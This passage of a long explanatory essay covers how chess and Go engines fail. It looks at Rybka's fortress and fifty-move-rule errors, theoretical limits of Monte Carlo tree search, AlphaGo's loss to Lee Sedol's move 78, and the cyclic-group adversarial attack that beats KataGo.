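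As the fifty-move limit approached, Rybka broke the position open with a pawn move, the only way left to avoid the draw. Copeland considers this move already a serious error. Rybka could still have set up a fortress of its own, but it was very short of time and did not. Nakamura broke through, promoted most of his pawns to bishops instead of queens, and gave checkmate on move 271.

Copeland, who watched some of these battles live, recalls that Nakamura and other masters found their methods by trial and error, and that the engine repeated the same strategic mistakes from game to game. This consistency helped its opponents; a human would probably have stopped taking the rooks.

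### Zappa's operator declines a draw

Rybka had made the same kind of mistake the year before, in a slower game. In September 2007 it played a ten-game match in Mexico City against another engine, Zappa, with an hour for each side plus 20 seconds a move. In the fourth game, Zappa had a secure fortress but no realistic way to win. Around move 100, Rybka's operator offered a draw and Zappa's declined.

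In *What a way to win*, the chess journalist Doggers recounts standing beside the board and asking why Zappa's operator had refused a draw. The operator knew that Rybka's score was above zero and that the fifty-move limit was near, and expected Rybka to sacrifice a pawn to keep the game going. Refusing carried little risk because Zappa could hold its fortress.

The moves on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Zappa versus Rybka 2007* page support this. Rybka, playing White, had last moved a pawn with 60.f5, and neither side had captured anything since. The count would have reached 100 with White's 110th move. Rybka played 109.h6, one move before the limit, and Zappa took the pawn with 109...Rxh6.

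That sacrifice probably did not lose the game by itself. The decisive damage seems to have come with 120.f6 Rf7 121.Qxd6 Rhxf6 122.Qe5 Rxb6+, in which Rybka lost two pawns and won one. The fifty-move rule explains the first pawn loss but not these later ones, because Zappa's capture on move 109 had reset the count and the next possible draw was still 80 plies away when Rybka played 120.f6.

Zappa checkmated on move 180 and won the match 5½–4½. With the other results unchanged, a draw in the fourth game would have tied the match.

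The pawn break sometimes succeeds. In a score a reader posted under Chess Daily News' *GM Fontaine vs Rybka* (2007), White moves the king back and forth while Black, apparently Rybka, manoeuvres its rooks behind locked pawns. The last pawn move was on move 32, and Black plays 82...b4 just in time to prevent a draw. White takes the pawn, which the annotator marks as a mistake, and Black's rooks enter through the open lines and win. An engine facing a certain draw can reasonably test its opponent with a pawn break if the break is safe. The break against Zappa was unsafe because Rybka had overestimated its position.

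### Too little depth or the wrong score

A deep enough search would have found these draws, since every line of waiting moves eventually reaches the fifty-move limit. But each spare pawn move can delay that limit by another hundred plies. In the Fritz game, the draw came 147 moves, or 294 plies, after the position was blocked. That is too deep to search, so in practice the evaluation has to detect that the position is blocked.

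More thinking time doesn't give an engine that recognition. Mackenzie gave a position from move 136 of that game to a newer version, Fritz 9, at full strength. It scored White 2.6 points ahead, and the score was the same after fifteen minutes. Mackenzie thought any human player could see within fifteen seconds that White's rooks had no way in. That was too confident, because a postscript to the post lists several ways for White to try an exchange sacrifice. Mackenzie had answers to them but left open whether the position was really drawn.

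The Zappa game also suggests that the evaluation was at fault. Zappa took the pawn on h6 immediately, so Rybka's search must have included the loss of that pawn. The exchange of pawns after 120.f6 took six plies, which an engine running on eight processor cores could easily search. Rybka almost certainly calculated those captures and overrated the resulting position. Doggers attributes its favorable score to a material advantage, but before 109.h6 Rybka had a queen and five pawns against two rooks, a bishop and a pawn, which is level on the usual scale, with a queen worth 9. The favorable score must have come from a higher value for the queen or from Rybka's advanced pawns.

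Search depth mattered more in the Nakamura game. Taking the rooks and avoiding the draw were evaluation errors, but Rybka missed its last defence when it had almost no time to search. With three minutes for 271 moves, each side averaged about two-thirds of a second per move. A slower game might have ended in a draw, although Rybka could still have allowed the blockade. Friedel's endgame is the only one of these cases that a few extra plies would clearly have fixed.

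### Engines since then

Mackenzie suggested a routine that detects blocked positions and steers away from them when the engine has more material. It is hard to decide when the routine should take effect, because many nearly blocked positions still have one possible pawn break.

Rybka's developers relied partly on a setting called contempt, which makes the engine score a draw as slightly worse than equality. ChessBase's *The Milov vs Rybka handicap match* (2008) reports the Rybka team's conclusion, after a match against a grandmaster, that Rybka 3 handled blocked positions much better than earlier versions, especially with high contempt. But it often closed the position itself when behind in material, as it was in handicap games, because that made a draw more likely. The developers still wanted to do more to avoid blocked positions.

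Contempt can help early in a game by discouraging the engine from locking the pawns, but it can do harm near the fifty-move limit by making the draw look even worse. With contempt set to half a point, an engine would accept a pawn sacrifice that it expected to leave it 0.4 points behind rather than a draw.

Engines after Rybka still had this weakness. In *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?* (2014), the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky found that Stockfish 5 failed to recognise that a locked position can be impossible to win. A reader's 2020 comment under Friedel's article describes a position in which White gives up a rook and then offers a bishop that Black can't take without causing stalemate, which is a draw. According to the reader, engines decline the bishop because they are far ahead in material, and most then fail to recognise that they can't win anyway. These are isolated examples, so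 they don't show how often the engines of 2025 and 2026 misjudge a fortress.

Stockfish versions from the 2020s gradually shrink the evaluation as the fifty-move count rises, by nearly half at the limit, so aimless moves become less attractive long before the draw enters the search. This encourages the engine to make a useful pawn move while it may still have a good one. It can also encourage an early sacrifice, because after forty quiet moves a score of +2.6 has shrunk by about a point, the value of a pawn. If the position is really a fortress, the reduced score of +1.6 is still too high.

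## Monte Carlo tree search and the moves it hardly examines

The chess engines in the last two sections searched most lines to roughly the same depth. Monte Carlo tree search has no set depth, and with unlimited time it would visit every move in every position. In the time a game allows, it spends most of its visits on a few lines, so its horizon is many moves ahead on those lines and only a few moves ahead on the rest. How long a neglected move goes without another visit depends on the rule for allocating visits.

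### The selection rule

At each position on the way down the tree, a program like AlphaGo picks the move with the highest value of

estimated value + c × prior × √N / (1 + n)

The estimated value is the average result of earlier visits to the move, from the point of view of the player choosing it. The prior is the policy network's probability for the move. *N* is the number of visits to the parent, the position where the player chooses the move, *n* is the number of those visits that continued with this move, and *c* is a constant set by the programmers. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, give the rule in this form for AlphaGo and its successors, with 2 and 4 as example values of *c*.

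The second term is a bonus for moves the search has rarely visited. It shrinks each time the search visits the move and grows slowly while the search visits other moves. The search therefore returns to every move eventually, though it takes a very long time to return to some.

If *c* = 1, a move with a prior of 0.001 has a bonus of 0.001 × √N before its first visit, when *n* is 0. If the move looks 0.05 worse than the best move, the bonus makes up the difference when √N reaches 50, after about 2,500 visits to the parent.

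If the value network then rates the move highly, the move's estimated value jumps and the search soon returns to it. But suppose the move only works because of a second move, which also has a prior of 0.001 and also looks 0.05 worse than the alternatives. The search first tries the second move after about 2,500 visits to the position before it, all of which must come through the first move. By then the first move's bonus has been divided by about 2,500, so √N has to reach about 125,000 to make up the same 0.05, which takes about 1.6 × 10^10 visits at the top of the tree.

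| Unlikely moves needed in the line | Visits before the search first reaches the last of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^10 |
| 3 | 6 × 10^23 |

Each extra move squares the number of visits needed and then multiplies it by 2,500. If the two moves had looked as good as their alternatives, about a million visits would have been enough to reach the second, so most of the delay comes from a small disadvantage in estimated value. In this example, the neglected move receives only about 20 of its parent's first million visits, and about 200 of the first hundred million.

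The calculation is simplified. It ignores the best move's own bonus, which raises the first two figures to about 4,300 and 4.5 × 10^10 if that move has nearly all the visits and nearly all the prior. With *c* = 4 these fall to roughly 1,500 and 350 million, though a larger *c* also sends more visits to moves that really are bad. An unvisited move has no average, so a program has to assume a value for it. The example also keeps the gap at 0.05, although in practice every visit changes the estimates, and it assumes that any expected reply between the two unlikely moves receives all the visits. Programs can also reuse part of the tree from the previous turn. The exact figures therefore don't predict any particular program's behavior, but the steep increase from one unlikely move to two doesn't depend on them.

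### Search traps

UCT, the older form of Monte Carlo tree search, has no priors and tries every legal move at a position before it repeats any of them. It can still miss a short forced loss because it scores each move by the average result of the simulations that pass through it.

Ramanujan and colleagues also measured how common level-*k* traps are, where *k* is the length of the opponent's forced win in plies. They played through 200 grandmaster games to several fixed points and looked for traps at levels 1, 3 and 5. After 47 plies, roughly 12 per cent of the positions contained one. In those positions a losing blunder was available and a program had to recognise it, but the grandmasters were not necessarily about to lose.

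They then compared UCT's scores for a trap move with its scores for good moves, letting UCT search about as many positions as minimax needed to find the trap. The table shows one chess position for each level. A move that is certain to lose should score −1.

| Trap level | Move UCT rated best | Move minimax rated best | Trap move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.092 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | +0.013 | −0.012 |
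| 5 | −0.056 | −0.063 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.009 | +0.004 |

UCT ranked the trap move below the others each time. But at level 7, its top-ranked move scored only 0.007 above the one that led to a forced loss, so a small sampling error could reverse the order. When the researchers started the search from inside the trap, UCT quickly found the level-3 loss. For level-7 traps, some runs found the loss after about five times minimax's effort, and several others never found it.

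The averages change slowly because most of the opponent's replies in a trap don't win, and random games played after those replies come out about even. The search also needs a separate answer to each defence. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* found that this makes the search time grow exponentially with the depth of the critical moves. As soon as the search finds a win against one defence, it shifts the losing side's visits to another. With two choices per turn, a player defending against a win *d* plies deep can force the search through 2^(*d*/2) different paths.

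Early mistakes also stay in a move's average. If a move has had *i* visits with an average of *v*, and every later visit returns a win (+1), the average takes *i* × (*t* − *v*)/(1 − *t*) more visits to reach a target *t*. A move that averaged 0 over its first 1,000 visits needs about 2,300 consecutive wins to reach 0.7.

The same paper tested this on an artificial game with two opening moves. One led to a win that was easy to find, and the other looked better on average but led to a loss hidden deep in the tree. UCT took about 560 iterations to settle on the winning move when its first few samples happened to favour it, and about 3,800 when they favoured the losing one.

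A better evaluation did not solve the problem in chess. UCT became much stronger when the researchers replaced random games with the evaluation formula from the program GNU Chess, scoring 96.5 per cent with 1,000 iterations against the random-game version with 10,000. Yet even with 50,000 iterations, it was only about as strong as a two-ply minimax search using the same formula. Positions where it could go wrong were also common in good play. In 52 per cent of 50 grandmaster games, an eight-ply search and a two-ply search gave significantly different values for the best move in at least one position.

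Ramanujan's team thought such traps were unlikely in Go, where the result depends on territory across the whole board. They thought this helped explain why UCT worked in Go but not in chess. That seems right for most positions, though capturing a very large group can decide a game of Go almost as abruptly as checkmate decides a game of chess. AlphaZero's later success in chess also limits how far the results apply, because its search uses neural-network guidance that UCT lacks.

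### Better playouts and solved positions

Monte Carlo search can suit tactical games, despite UCT's difficulties in chess. The abstract of *Trade-Offs in Sampling-Based Adversarial Planning* describes Mancala, a game of moving seeds or stones between pits, as the first game its authors knew of where UCT and minimax both did well with little modification. According to *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Heuristic Evaluations using Implicit Minimax Backups* (Lanctot, Winands and colleagues, 2014), Monte Carlo programs with an evaluation function outperformed minimax programs using the same function in Lines of Action and Amazons.

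Lanctot's team worked partly on Breakthrough, in which a player wins by getting one piece to the far side of the board. Earlier researchers had found it especially hard for Monte Carlo search because of its traps. Part of the difficulty came from the playouts, the sample games that finish each line, because a random player often misses a win in one move. The team made the playouts take immediate wins, block immediate losses and favour captures of undefended pieces. This version won 94.3 per cent of its games against one with purely random playouts.

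Another repair, MCTS-Solver, addresses averaging directly. When a line reaches the end of the game, the program records the result as proven and passes it up the tree. A position is a proven win if one move leads to a proven win, and a proven loss if every move leads to a proven win for the opponent. Once the search has proved that the opponent wins after a trap move, it ignores the hundreds of earlier visits that made the move look harmless. Lanctot and his coauthors used the solver in all their experiments because it added almost no overhead and never made the program weaker.

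They also added a compromise for lines that don't reach the end of the game. For each position, the program stored both the usual average and a minimax value calculated from an evaluation formula, and its selection rule used a weighted mix of the two. In Breakthrough, a program that gave the minimax value a weight of 0.4 won 82.3 per cent of its games against the same program without the minimax value.

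These methods improve how the program uses a refutation once the search finds it, but they don't guarantee that the search will visit it. The solver also needs lines that reach the end of the game. A winning attack in Breakthrough ends the game at once, but a game of Go can formally continue for another hundred moves after a player loses a huge group, so the solver usually can't prove a win or loss when the group dies.

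### The worst case

Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, looked for the longest delay that the selection rule could cause. Their example is a chain of *D* decisions with no opponent. At each decision, the search can either leave the chain with a reward or continue. With *D* = 20, leaving at the first decision gives a reward of 0.95, at the second 0.90, and so on down to 0. A search that continues all 20 times receives a reward of 1.

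Each step along the chain makes the next available reward 0.05 smaller, the same gap as in the worked example, and the search has to take many of these steps in a row before it finds the payoff that justifies them. Exhaustive search would be easy, since a tree with two choices at each of 20 levels has only about a million endpoints.

Orseau and Munos adapted the proof to AlphaGo's selection rule, with equal priors for both choices. They show that if the search visits a position in the chain *m* times before it finds the full reward, it must visit the position one step earlier at least (*m*/*aD*)^2 times, where *a* is *c* times the prior. Once *m* is large, this roughly squares the number of visits at each step back to the root. For *D* = 20 and *c* = 4, their general formula gives at least 2^256 visits, or about 10^77. The paper prints a figure above 10^200, which doesn't follow from the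 formula, but no computer could make either number of visits.

The 2007 paper gave an even larger figure, 10^156,837, for a variant of UCT at the same depth. Orseau and Munos corrected an oversight in the paper's proof, but the main conclusion still holds. The time needed grows super-exponentially as the chain gets longer. For AlphaGo's rule, it grows as an exponential of an exponential. For standard UCT, the lower bound is a tower of exponentials whose height increases with the length of the chain.

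Coquelin and Munos argued that the rule is too "optimistic" about its early averages and so explores too little. They proposed a much larger bonus near the root, where estimates take longest to correct. This gives a far better worst-case guarantee, but the search must divide its visits almost evenly between moves for a time that grows exponentially with depth, which removes most of the benefit of selective search.

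The chain is deliberately unfair, and a policy network that favoured continuing would shorten the delay enormously. Orseau and Munos also note that the bound fails for a program that never revisits a finished line, as MCTS-Solver allows, so they assume an infinite tree with no finished lines. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2024) repeats the bound when comparing AlphaGo's method with a different search algorithm, and warns that such examples don't make the other algorithm better for games against an opponent. The bound rules out a general guarantee that Monte Carlo search will find a hidden line in reasonable time, but it doesn't show how often real games contain such lines.

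### When more search makes the choice worse

Extra search eventually helps in the chain, but *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* describes games in which it can make the program's decisions worse. Researchers had found this effect, called lookahead pathology, in minimax in the 1980s. According to a later analysis summarised in the paper, the effect was strongest in games with many legal moves, little similarity between neighbouring positions and an evaluation with few distinct values. It was not widespread in real games, though it could occur in some parts of chess and some variants of Kalah, a Mancala game.

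In the paper's artificial games, every position is either won or lost. A player with a won position always has at least one move that keeps the win. The critical rate is the probability that each other move loses the win. At a rate of 0, every move from a won position keeps the win, and at a rate of 1, only one does.

Suppose the critical rate is 1, each position has two legal moves, and the program is in a won position. One of the program's moves keeps the win and the other loses it. The table gives the share of positions further down the tree that are still won for the program, counting all continuations equally.

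| Plies from the current position | After the right move | After the wrong move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 6 | 68.8% | 65.6% |
| 8 | 67.2% | 66.4% |

A perfect evaluation of the two positions one ply ahead would identify the right move. Eight plies ahead, the averages differ by less than one percentage point, even with a perfect evaluation. The lines leading to deeper positions contain more blunders by both sides, and these gradually hide the difference that the first move made. Minimax with a perfect evaluation would still find the right move, because it scores each position by the best move available to the player whose turn it is.

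The paper proves that UCT shows this pathology at a critical rate of 1, even with a perfect evaluation, if its exploration constant is at least √(*N*³/(2 log *N*)) for a search of *N* positions. For 100 positions that is about 330, whereas Ramanujan's chess experiments used 0.4. A constant that large makes the search spread its visits almost evenly, and the theorem covers only that case. A normal search concentrates on the moves that score well, which brings its averages closer to minimax values. The paper also reports the pathology in experiments with various imperfect evaluations, in a range of its games.

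Chess has some of the necessary structure. In samples of about 20,000 positions evaluated with the engine Stockfish, 40 to 50 per cent had an estimated critical rate above 0.9, meaning that more than nine-tenths of the alternatives to the best move changed which side the engine rated as ahead. Later in the game, most positions had a rate either below 0.1 or above 0.9. These results make the artificial games a reasonable model of sharp positions, but they don't show that a strong chess or Go program would play worse with more time.

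### AlphaGo and move 78

The best-known failure of this kind of search came in March 2016 in Seoul, in the fourth game of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, a winner of 18 world titles. AlphaGo won the match 4–1. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) records that AlphaGo, playing Black, held a strong position for the first half of the fourth game. Lee then broke open its large area in the centre with move 78. AlphaGo made a mistake on move 79 and resigned after 180 moves.

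DeepMind wrote on Google's blog that move 78 had "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played". It gave the same figure for a famous AlphaGo move in the second game, and explained it there as the chance that a human would choose the move. Both figures probably came from the policy network, which DeepMind had trained on human games. Under the worked example's assumptions, a move with that prior gets its first visit after about 250,000 visits to its parent. A Go player posting as Uberdude made a similar point in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, arguing that AlphaGo could have done only a little analysis of the move before Lee played it, and so had less to reuse.

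The low prior explains why AlphaGo was unprepared for the move, but not why it answered badly. Once Lee had played the move, AlphaGo could spend its whole search on the resulting position, so whatever it missed then must have been among its own replies or further down the tree.

NPR's *After three losses Master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes posts by Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, on how the program's estimate then changed. The value network's output was around 70 per cent at move 79 and "dived on move 87". If move 79 was the decisive mistake, it was also AlphaGo's last chance to save the game, and the warning came eight plies too late. Monte Carlo search can easily look eight plies ahead on a line that its networks favour, so depth alone does not fully explain the mistake. The full distance to a recognisable loss was greater than eight plies, however, because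 the search at move 87 was itself looking ahead.

A steady estimate of the chance of winning did not help distinguish a blunder from a good sacrifice. In the fifth game, AlphaGo made an exchange that killed one of its own groups, and the professional Fan Hui wondered whether it had blundered again. Fan (2016), in *Challenge Match*, checked the program's data and found that its estimated chance of winning had barely changed. This time the program was right, or at least not badly wrong. Its estimate was above 70 per cent ten moves later and 92 per cent by move 144, and it won. But in the fourth game, the estimate had also looked good when the program made its mistake.

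Late in the fourth game, after its estimated chance of winning had fallen, AlphaGo played strange moves that lost points and seemed to test Lee, according to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*. AlphaGo chose moves to maximise that chance, not its score, so giving up points made no difference by that measure if it was going to lose anyway. Averaging may have made the moves look better than they were. When a threat has only one good answer, the search's visits to the other answers raise the threat's average value until the search settles on the right one. Such threats also delay the loss, as White's sacrifices did in Berliner's example.

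Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's main developers, discussed the mistake at a computer games conference in Leiden on 29 June 2016. Leiden University's *The power of AlphaGo is in the use of neural networks* (2016) reports on the event, and notes on his talk appear in *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, a forum thread started by wineandgolover. Huang's slide gave two explanations, each with a question mark. One was a horizon effect, with the answer too deep in the tree, and the other was a weak value network that had seen too few similar positions in training.

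Huang said that the latest version played the position correctly. The forum user who took the notes understood that the team had mostly trained the program more. That doesn't show which explanation was right, because the extra training could have raised the prior of the correct reply, improved the estimates at the end of each line, or both. Giving the old networks more search from move 79 would have tested the depth explanation by showing whether they found the reply.

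## The encircled group that beats KataGo

Researchers found a mistake in KataGo that they could reproduce, unlike AlphaGo's mistake against Lee Sedol, which happened once and left its developers able only to suggest explanations. In 2022 and 2023, Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that captures a large group of KataGo's stones by encircling it. The captured group is cyclic, meaning that its connected stones form a loop around other stones. The adversary won 97 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo, which was set to play much better than the best human players.

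### Training against a frozen victim

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. The adversary learned from about a million games against fixed copies of KataGo. It trained only on the positions where it was to move, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. Its small network started with random weights, and one evaluation takes about a fiftieth of the computation that KataGo's network needs.

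The adversary uses a modified form of Monte Carlo tree search. When it is the victim's turn in a line, the search runs the victim's policy network on the position and draws a move from the resulting probabilities, rather than looking for the best reply. An ordinary search lowers its estimate of a trap once it finds the refutation, but here the trap keeps a high value as long as the victim's network rarely plays the refutation. Trappy minimax had to estimate from shallow scores which mistakes would tempt an opponent, whereas the adversary can query the opponent's network, although it has no access to its weights.

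An adversary that started as a random network would lose nearly every game against full-strength KataGo and learn slowly. Wang's team therefore first trained it against an early, weak version of KataGo that did not search, and switched to a later version whenever the adversary won more than half its games. The team then increased the strongest version's search in steps, up to 131,072 visits per move.

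Training the adversary took about 2,223 GPU-days, where a GPU-day is one V100 graphics processor running for a day. KataGo's training had taken at least 15,881, so the adversary needed about 14 per cent as much computation. It played less than 2 per cent as many games, but the later ones took a lot of computation because the victim searched so much before each move.

An earlier adversary used a simpler trick to beat KataGo when it played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. The team added a rule that prevented these passes and repeated the training, which produced the cyclic attack. That attack also beats KataGo without the added rule.

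The adversary is otherwise a poor Go player. Tony Wang, a novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and it earned a beginner's rank of about 17 kyu over more than 2,300 public games on the Go server KGS. It doesn't beat KataGo by looking further ahead. It did best with 128 to 600 visits per move, and more search did not improve its results.

### One game from bait to capture

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, analysed a game in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move. KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90 per cent before move 10, and a strong human player would also have had a large advantage with Black.

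At move 20, the adversary began building a small group in one quarter of the board. The group was dead by normal standards and served as bait. Elsewhere the adversary played close to the edge and let Black dominate the centre. The team suspects this made the later encirclement easier, because KataGo tends not to respond to moves in areas where it is already strong.

From move 74, the adversary used the apparently dead stones to start surrounding Black's stones in the top left. The encirclement took more than a hundred moves, during which the adversary led Black into forming an isolated group that looped round and connected to itself.

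KataGo, playing Black, could still have saved the group at move 189 and won by a huge margin. Several straightforward moves would have worked, and the analysis suggests that even someone with only a few months' experience might have found one. KataGo played elsewhere, and the group could no longer escape. The game continued for another 109 moves, but KataGo had no chance of recovering. (One sentence in the paper attributes move 189 to the adversary, but Black makes the odd-numbered moves, and the caption to the position treats it as the victim's error.)

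The attack usually decides the game by a wide margin, whichever side wins. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists ten games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight, seven of them by more than 100 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5 points.

Pelrine also examined ten games that the adversary lost. In every one, the adversary had led KataGo to form a loop, or a loop with one stone missing. In four games, the adversary could have captured the group immediately or on its next turn, but gave KataGo time to save it. Some of these failures occurred because the adversary modelled KataGo using only its policy network, without search. It therefore predicted that KataGo wouldn't defend the group, and delayed the capture.

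In the other six games, KataGo broke through the encirclement or connected the loop to another group. It may not have detected the danger, as the moves were also typical of a player tidying up a won game.

### Human players copy the attack

Pelrine learned the method from the adversary's game records and then used it without a computer's help. The attacker places a group and lures the program into closing a loop of stones around it. The attacker then surrounds the loop and makes its capture certain before the program defends. Meanwhile, the attacker has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

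*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 explainer for general readers, adds practical advice. The inner group should have barely enough room to live, and the outer encirclement can be light as long as the loop can't break out. The program often plays small, safe moves elsewhere while the attacker fills the loop's liberties, which gives the attacker the extra turns needed to win a race that may look impossible at the start.

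Closing the loop can be the right move. In a game against KataGo at 100,000 visits, Pelrine arranged the stones so that by move 95 KataGo's best move was to close the loop. Its error came later, when it failed to defend the loop.

The following table gives the stages of four of Pelrine's games, using the positions that Wang and colleagues published.

| Opponent | Trap laid out by | Loop surrounded by | End of the game |
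|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 100,000 visits | Move 36 | Move 122 | Resigned at move 210 |
| Leela Zero, 100,000 visits | Move 61 | Move 156 | Resigned at move 199 |
| JBXKata005 | Move 41 | Move 133 | Resigned at move 237 |
| JBXKata005 with nine handicap stones | Move 38 | Move 141 | Resigned at move 227 |

Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a custom version of KataGo and the strongest program then available on KGS. According to *Human games*, a page on the project's website, he captured the cyclic group in the remaining game too, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

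Pelrine also won after giving the program three, five and nine handicap stones, which are extra moves at the start of the game. A professional given nine stones would almost certainly beat any opponent, human or machine. In the nine-stone game, the encirclement had many weaknesses at move 141, and the program could easily have made its group live or captured key stones.

The attack also works against programs other than KataGo. Pelrine won six of nine games at 4,096 visits against Leela Zero, an independent open-source program, as well as the game in the table. Other people have since used cyclic attacks against several more programs. The trained adversary did worse against other programs without further training, winning 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, but its search was still using KataGo's network to predict their moves.

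KataGo's creator, David Wu, already knew about the underlying weakness. Posting as lightvector in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, he recalled that people first noticed it in about 2020 or 2021, and that Leela Zero, ELF and probably MiniGo shared it. It seemed to matter little because positions with large loops are so rare, but the adversary showed that a player could create them in game after game.

A person can carry out the attack, so it can't depend on an exact sequence of moves, a precise pattern of stones, or Pelrine calculating further than a program that examines 100,000 positions per move.

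### What the victim estimates during the game

KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning often stays above 99 per cent until one move before the capture, by which time the group has usually been beyond saving for several moves. TechSpot's *Human Go player thoroughly beats AI* quotes Pelrine as saying that a human would find the danger "quite easy to spot".

Wang and colleagues measured these errors over many games with KataGo searching 4,096 visits per move, so they are not just errors of the raw network. The measure was cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. In a game that KataGo goes on to lose, estimating its chance of winning at 50 per cent gives a penalty of about 0.7, and estimating it at 99 per cent gives about 4.6. In the games the adversary won, KataGo's average penalty stayed above its level in ordinary self-play until about 40 to 50 moves before the end.

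Not every game has a single, clean reversal. In one randomly selected game, KataGo's estimate swung wildly between moves 248 and 272, during a ko fight, before settling on a loss. The adversary's estimates changed much more slowly and were less extreme.

### Breaking the loop with one stone

A network might reasonably rate a position as won if the danger depends on a long and difficult sequence, so KataGo's high confidence alone doesn't show why it misses the capture. To test whether the loop itself was responsible, the team built pairs of almost identical positions, with the loop closed in one and open in the other.

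One pair of positions came from a game between Pelrine and KataGo. Changing the colour of one stone opens the loop. This change alters the score by at most one point and does not affect the best next moves, any group's liberties or which groups live or die. KataGo's group is dead in both positions, yet many versions of its network evaluate them very differently.

The network evaluated these positions without any search, so the difference must come from the evaluation, not from limited depth or neglected moves. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu reported similar results from other positions. The misjudgement usually disappeared when an edit opened the loop but left the inner group completely surrounded. When the loop was closed, it occurred whether the liberties lay outside the loop or between the loop and the inner group.

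Wang's team also compared the network's internal numbers for the closed and open loops. The network processes the board in about 40 layers. Each layer has 256 channels, and each channel is a grid with one of these numbers for every point on the board.

The network's activations for the positions with and without the loop were fairly similar at layer 25, but at layer 26 two or three channels differed across the entire board. The same channels stood out when the team compared the original network with a version retrained on cyclic positions. They also responded, more weakly, in a pair of positions where KataGo's group was safe with or without the loop. As a control, the team made a small change to a position where the loop was already open, and these channels showed nothing unusual.

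The error may begin before layer 26. Other measurements show the retrained network diverging from the original at around layer 16, and more sharply at layers 21 and 22. The team therefore suggested that the channels at layer 26 might be the most affected part of the network rather than the root cause.

The comparison also doesn't prove that these channels cause the wrong estimate. A direct test would be to overwrite their values during an evaluation and check whether the estimate changes. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* describes using this kind of experiment to help identify the parts of Leela Zero's network that handle another Go tactic.

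### How a loop could mislead the network

Wu's explanation starts with how a convolutional network processes the board. At each layer, a point receives information mainly from its immediate neighbours, so information about a distant liberty has to pass along the group one step at a time. KataGo also has components that combine information from the whole board, but Wu thinks the network could still learn to count liberties by passing totals between neighbouring stones.

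Suppose the network counts a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. If it has counted three liberties to the east of a stone, and the stone adds one more, it passes a total of four to the west. This method can count every liberty once in a group that branches like a tree, but in a loop the total can travel all the way round and be added to again. Unless the network also tracks where each liberty came from, a loop with eight liberties could appear to have sixteen after another circuit, and so seem much safer than it is.

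Wu estimated that fewer than one in a thousand normal games contain a large loop in a group that isn't already safe for other reasons. Self-play therefore did little to train the network to use a more complicated method that also works for loops.

The explainer's author doubted that this fully explained the failure, because KataGo can solve simpler problems in which a group has liberties inside it. Wu replied that this supported the theory. KataGo solves those problems when there is no large loop and fails when there is one, so the loop must cause the failure.

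A player needs to know how many moves a capture would really take, and KataGo's network has to work this out for itself. A separate routine calculates liberties and supplies them to the network, an apparent safeguard against miscounting, but a capture can take more moves than the group has liberties. In a comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Wu gives the example of a group with two liberties that takes three moves to capture, because the attacker must first make a preparatory move.

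In the same comment, Wu suggested that the network might also count eyes more than once. This would explain its extreme confidence particularly well, because a group with two or more eyes almost always lives in the training games, whatever surrounds it. A group with many liberties but no eyes can still die, so errors from an inflated liberty count should be less consistent. Wu recommended that researchers study eyes first, since the effect should be easier to isolate.

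Loops also break some rules that people use. A false eye looks like an eye, but its owner normally has to fill it to keep the surrounding stones connected. Wu explained in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* (March 2026) that an eye is usually false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. Yet a looped group can live with two eyes that are false by this rule, a shape called a two-headed dragon. People can usually learn this exception from an explanation and a few examples, but a network needs many examples in its training data.

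Wu was more than 70 per cent confident in the general explanation in 2023, but said in the 2026 interview that nobody was entirely sure why networks make this mistake. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues found that cyclic attacks also beat a Go program built on a vision transformer, a type of network whose layers can directly combine information from distant parts of the board. This counts against a purely convolutional cause. The rarity of large loops in training is a more plausible cause, since it applies to both kinds of network.

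### Comparison with Berliner's bishop

Both Berliner's chess program and KataGo lose material that a human player can see is in danger. The details differ considerably:

| | Berliner's bishop | KataGo's cyclic group |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation by the opponent | None needed | Often more than 100 moves |
| Can the program still prevent the loss? | No | Yes, until the last saving move |
| Distance from the decision to the loss | Four plies, or six after the pawn sacrifice | About six to eight plies on average |
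| What the program does | Gives up material to delay the loss | Plays elsewhere because the group seems safe |
| Effect of the error | It loses more than the bishop | It loses a group it could have saved |

The figure of six to eight plies comes from two samples of 25 games each, in which Wang and colleagues measured moves-to-capture. In a later game on *Adversarial policies in Go*, a retrained version of KataGo had its last chance to save the group at move 210 and lost it seven moves later, at move 217.

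The stretch can look much longer on the board, because a doomed group may stay there while the players make moves elsewhere. In Pelrine's game against JBXKata005 without a handicap, the cyclic group was already beyond saving at move 189, but Pelrine didn't capture it until move 237. The team therefore based its measurements on the fastest possible capture, plus any delaying moves the victim actually played.

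KataGo's search stops before the capture and relies on the network's mistaken estimate that the group is safe. This error fits the broad definition in the abstract of Berliner's 1973 paper, which attributes the horizon effect to an interaction between the evaluation and the rules for ending a search.

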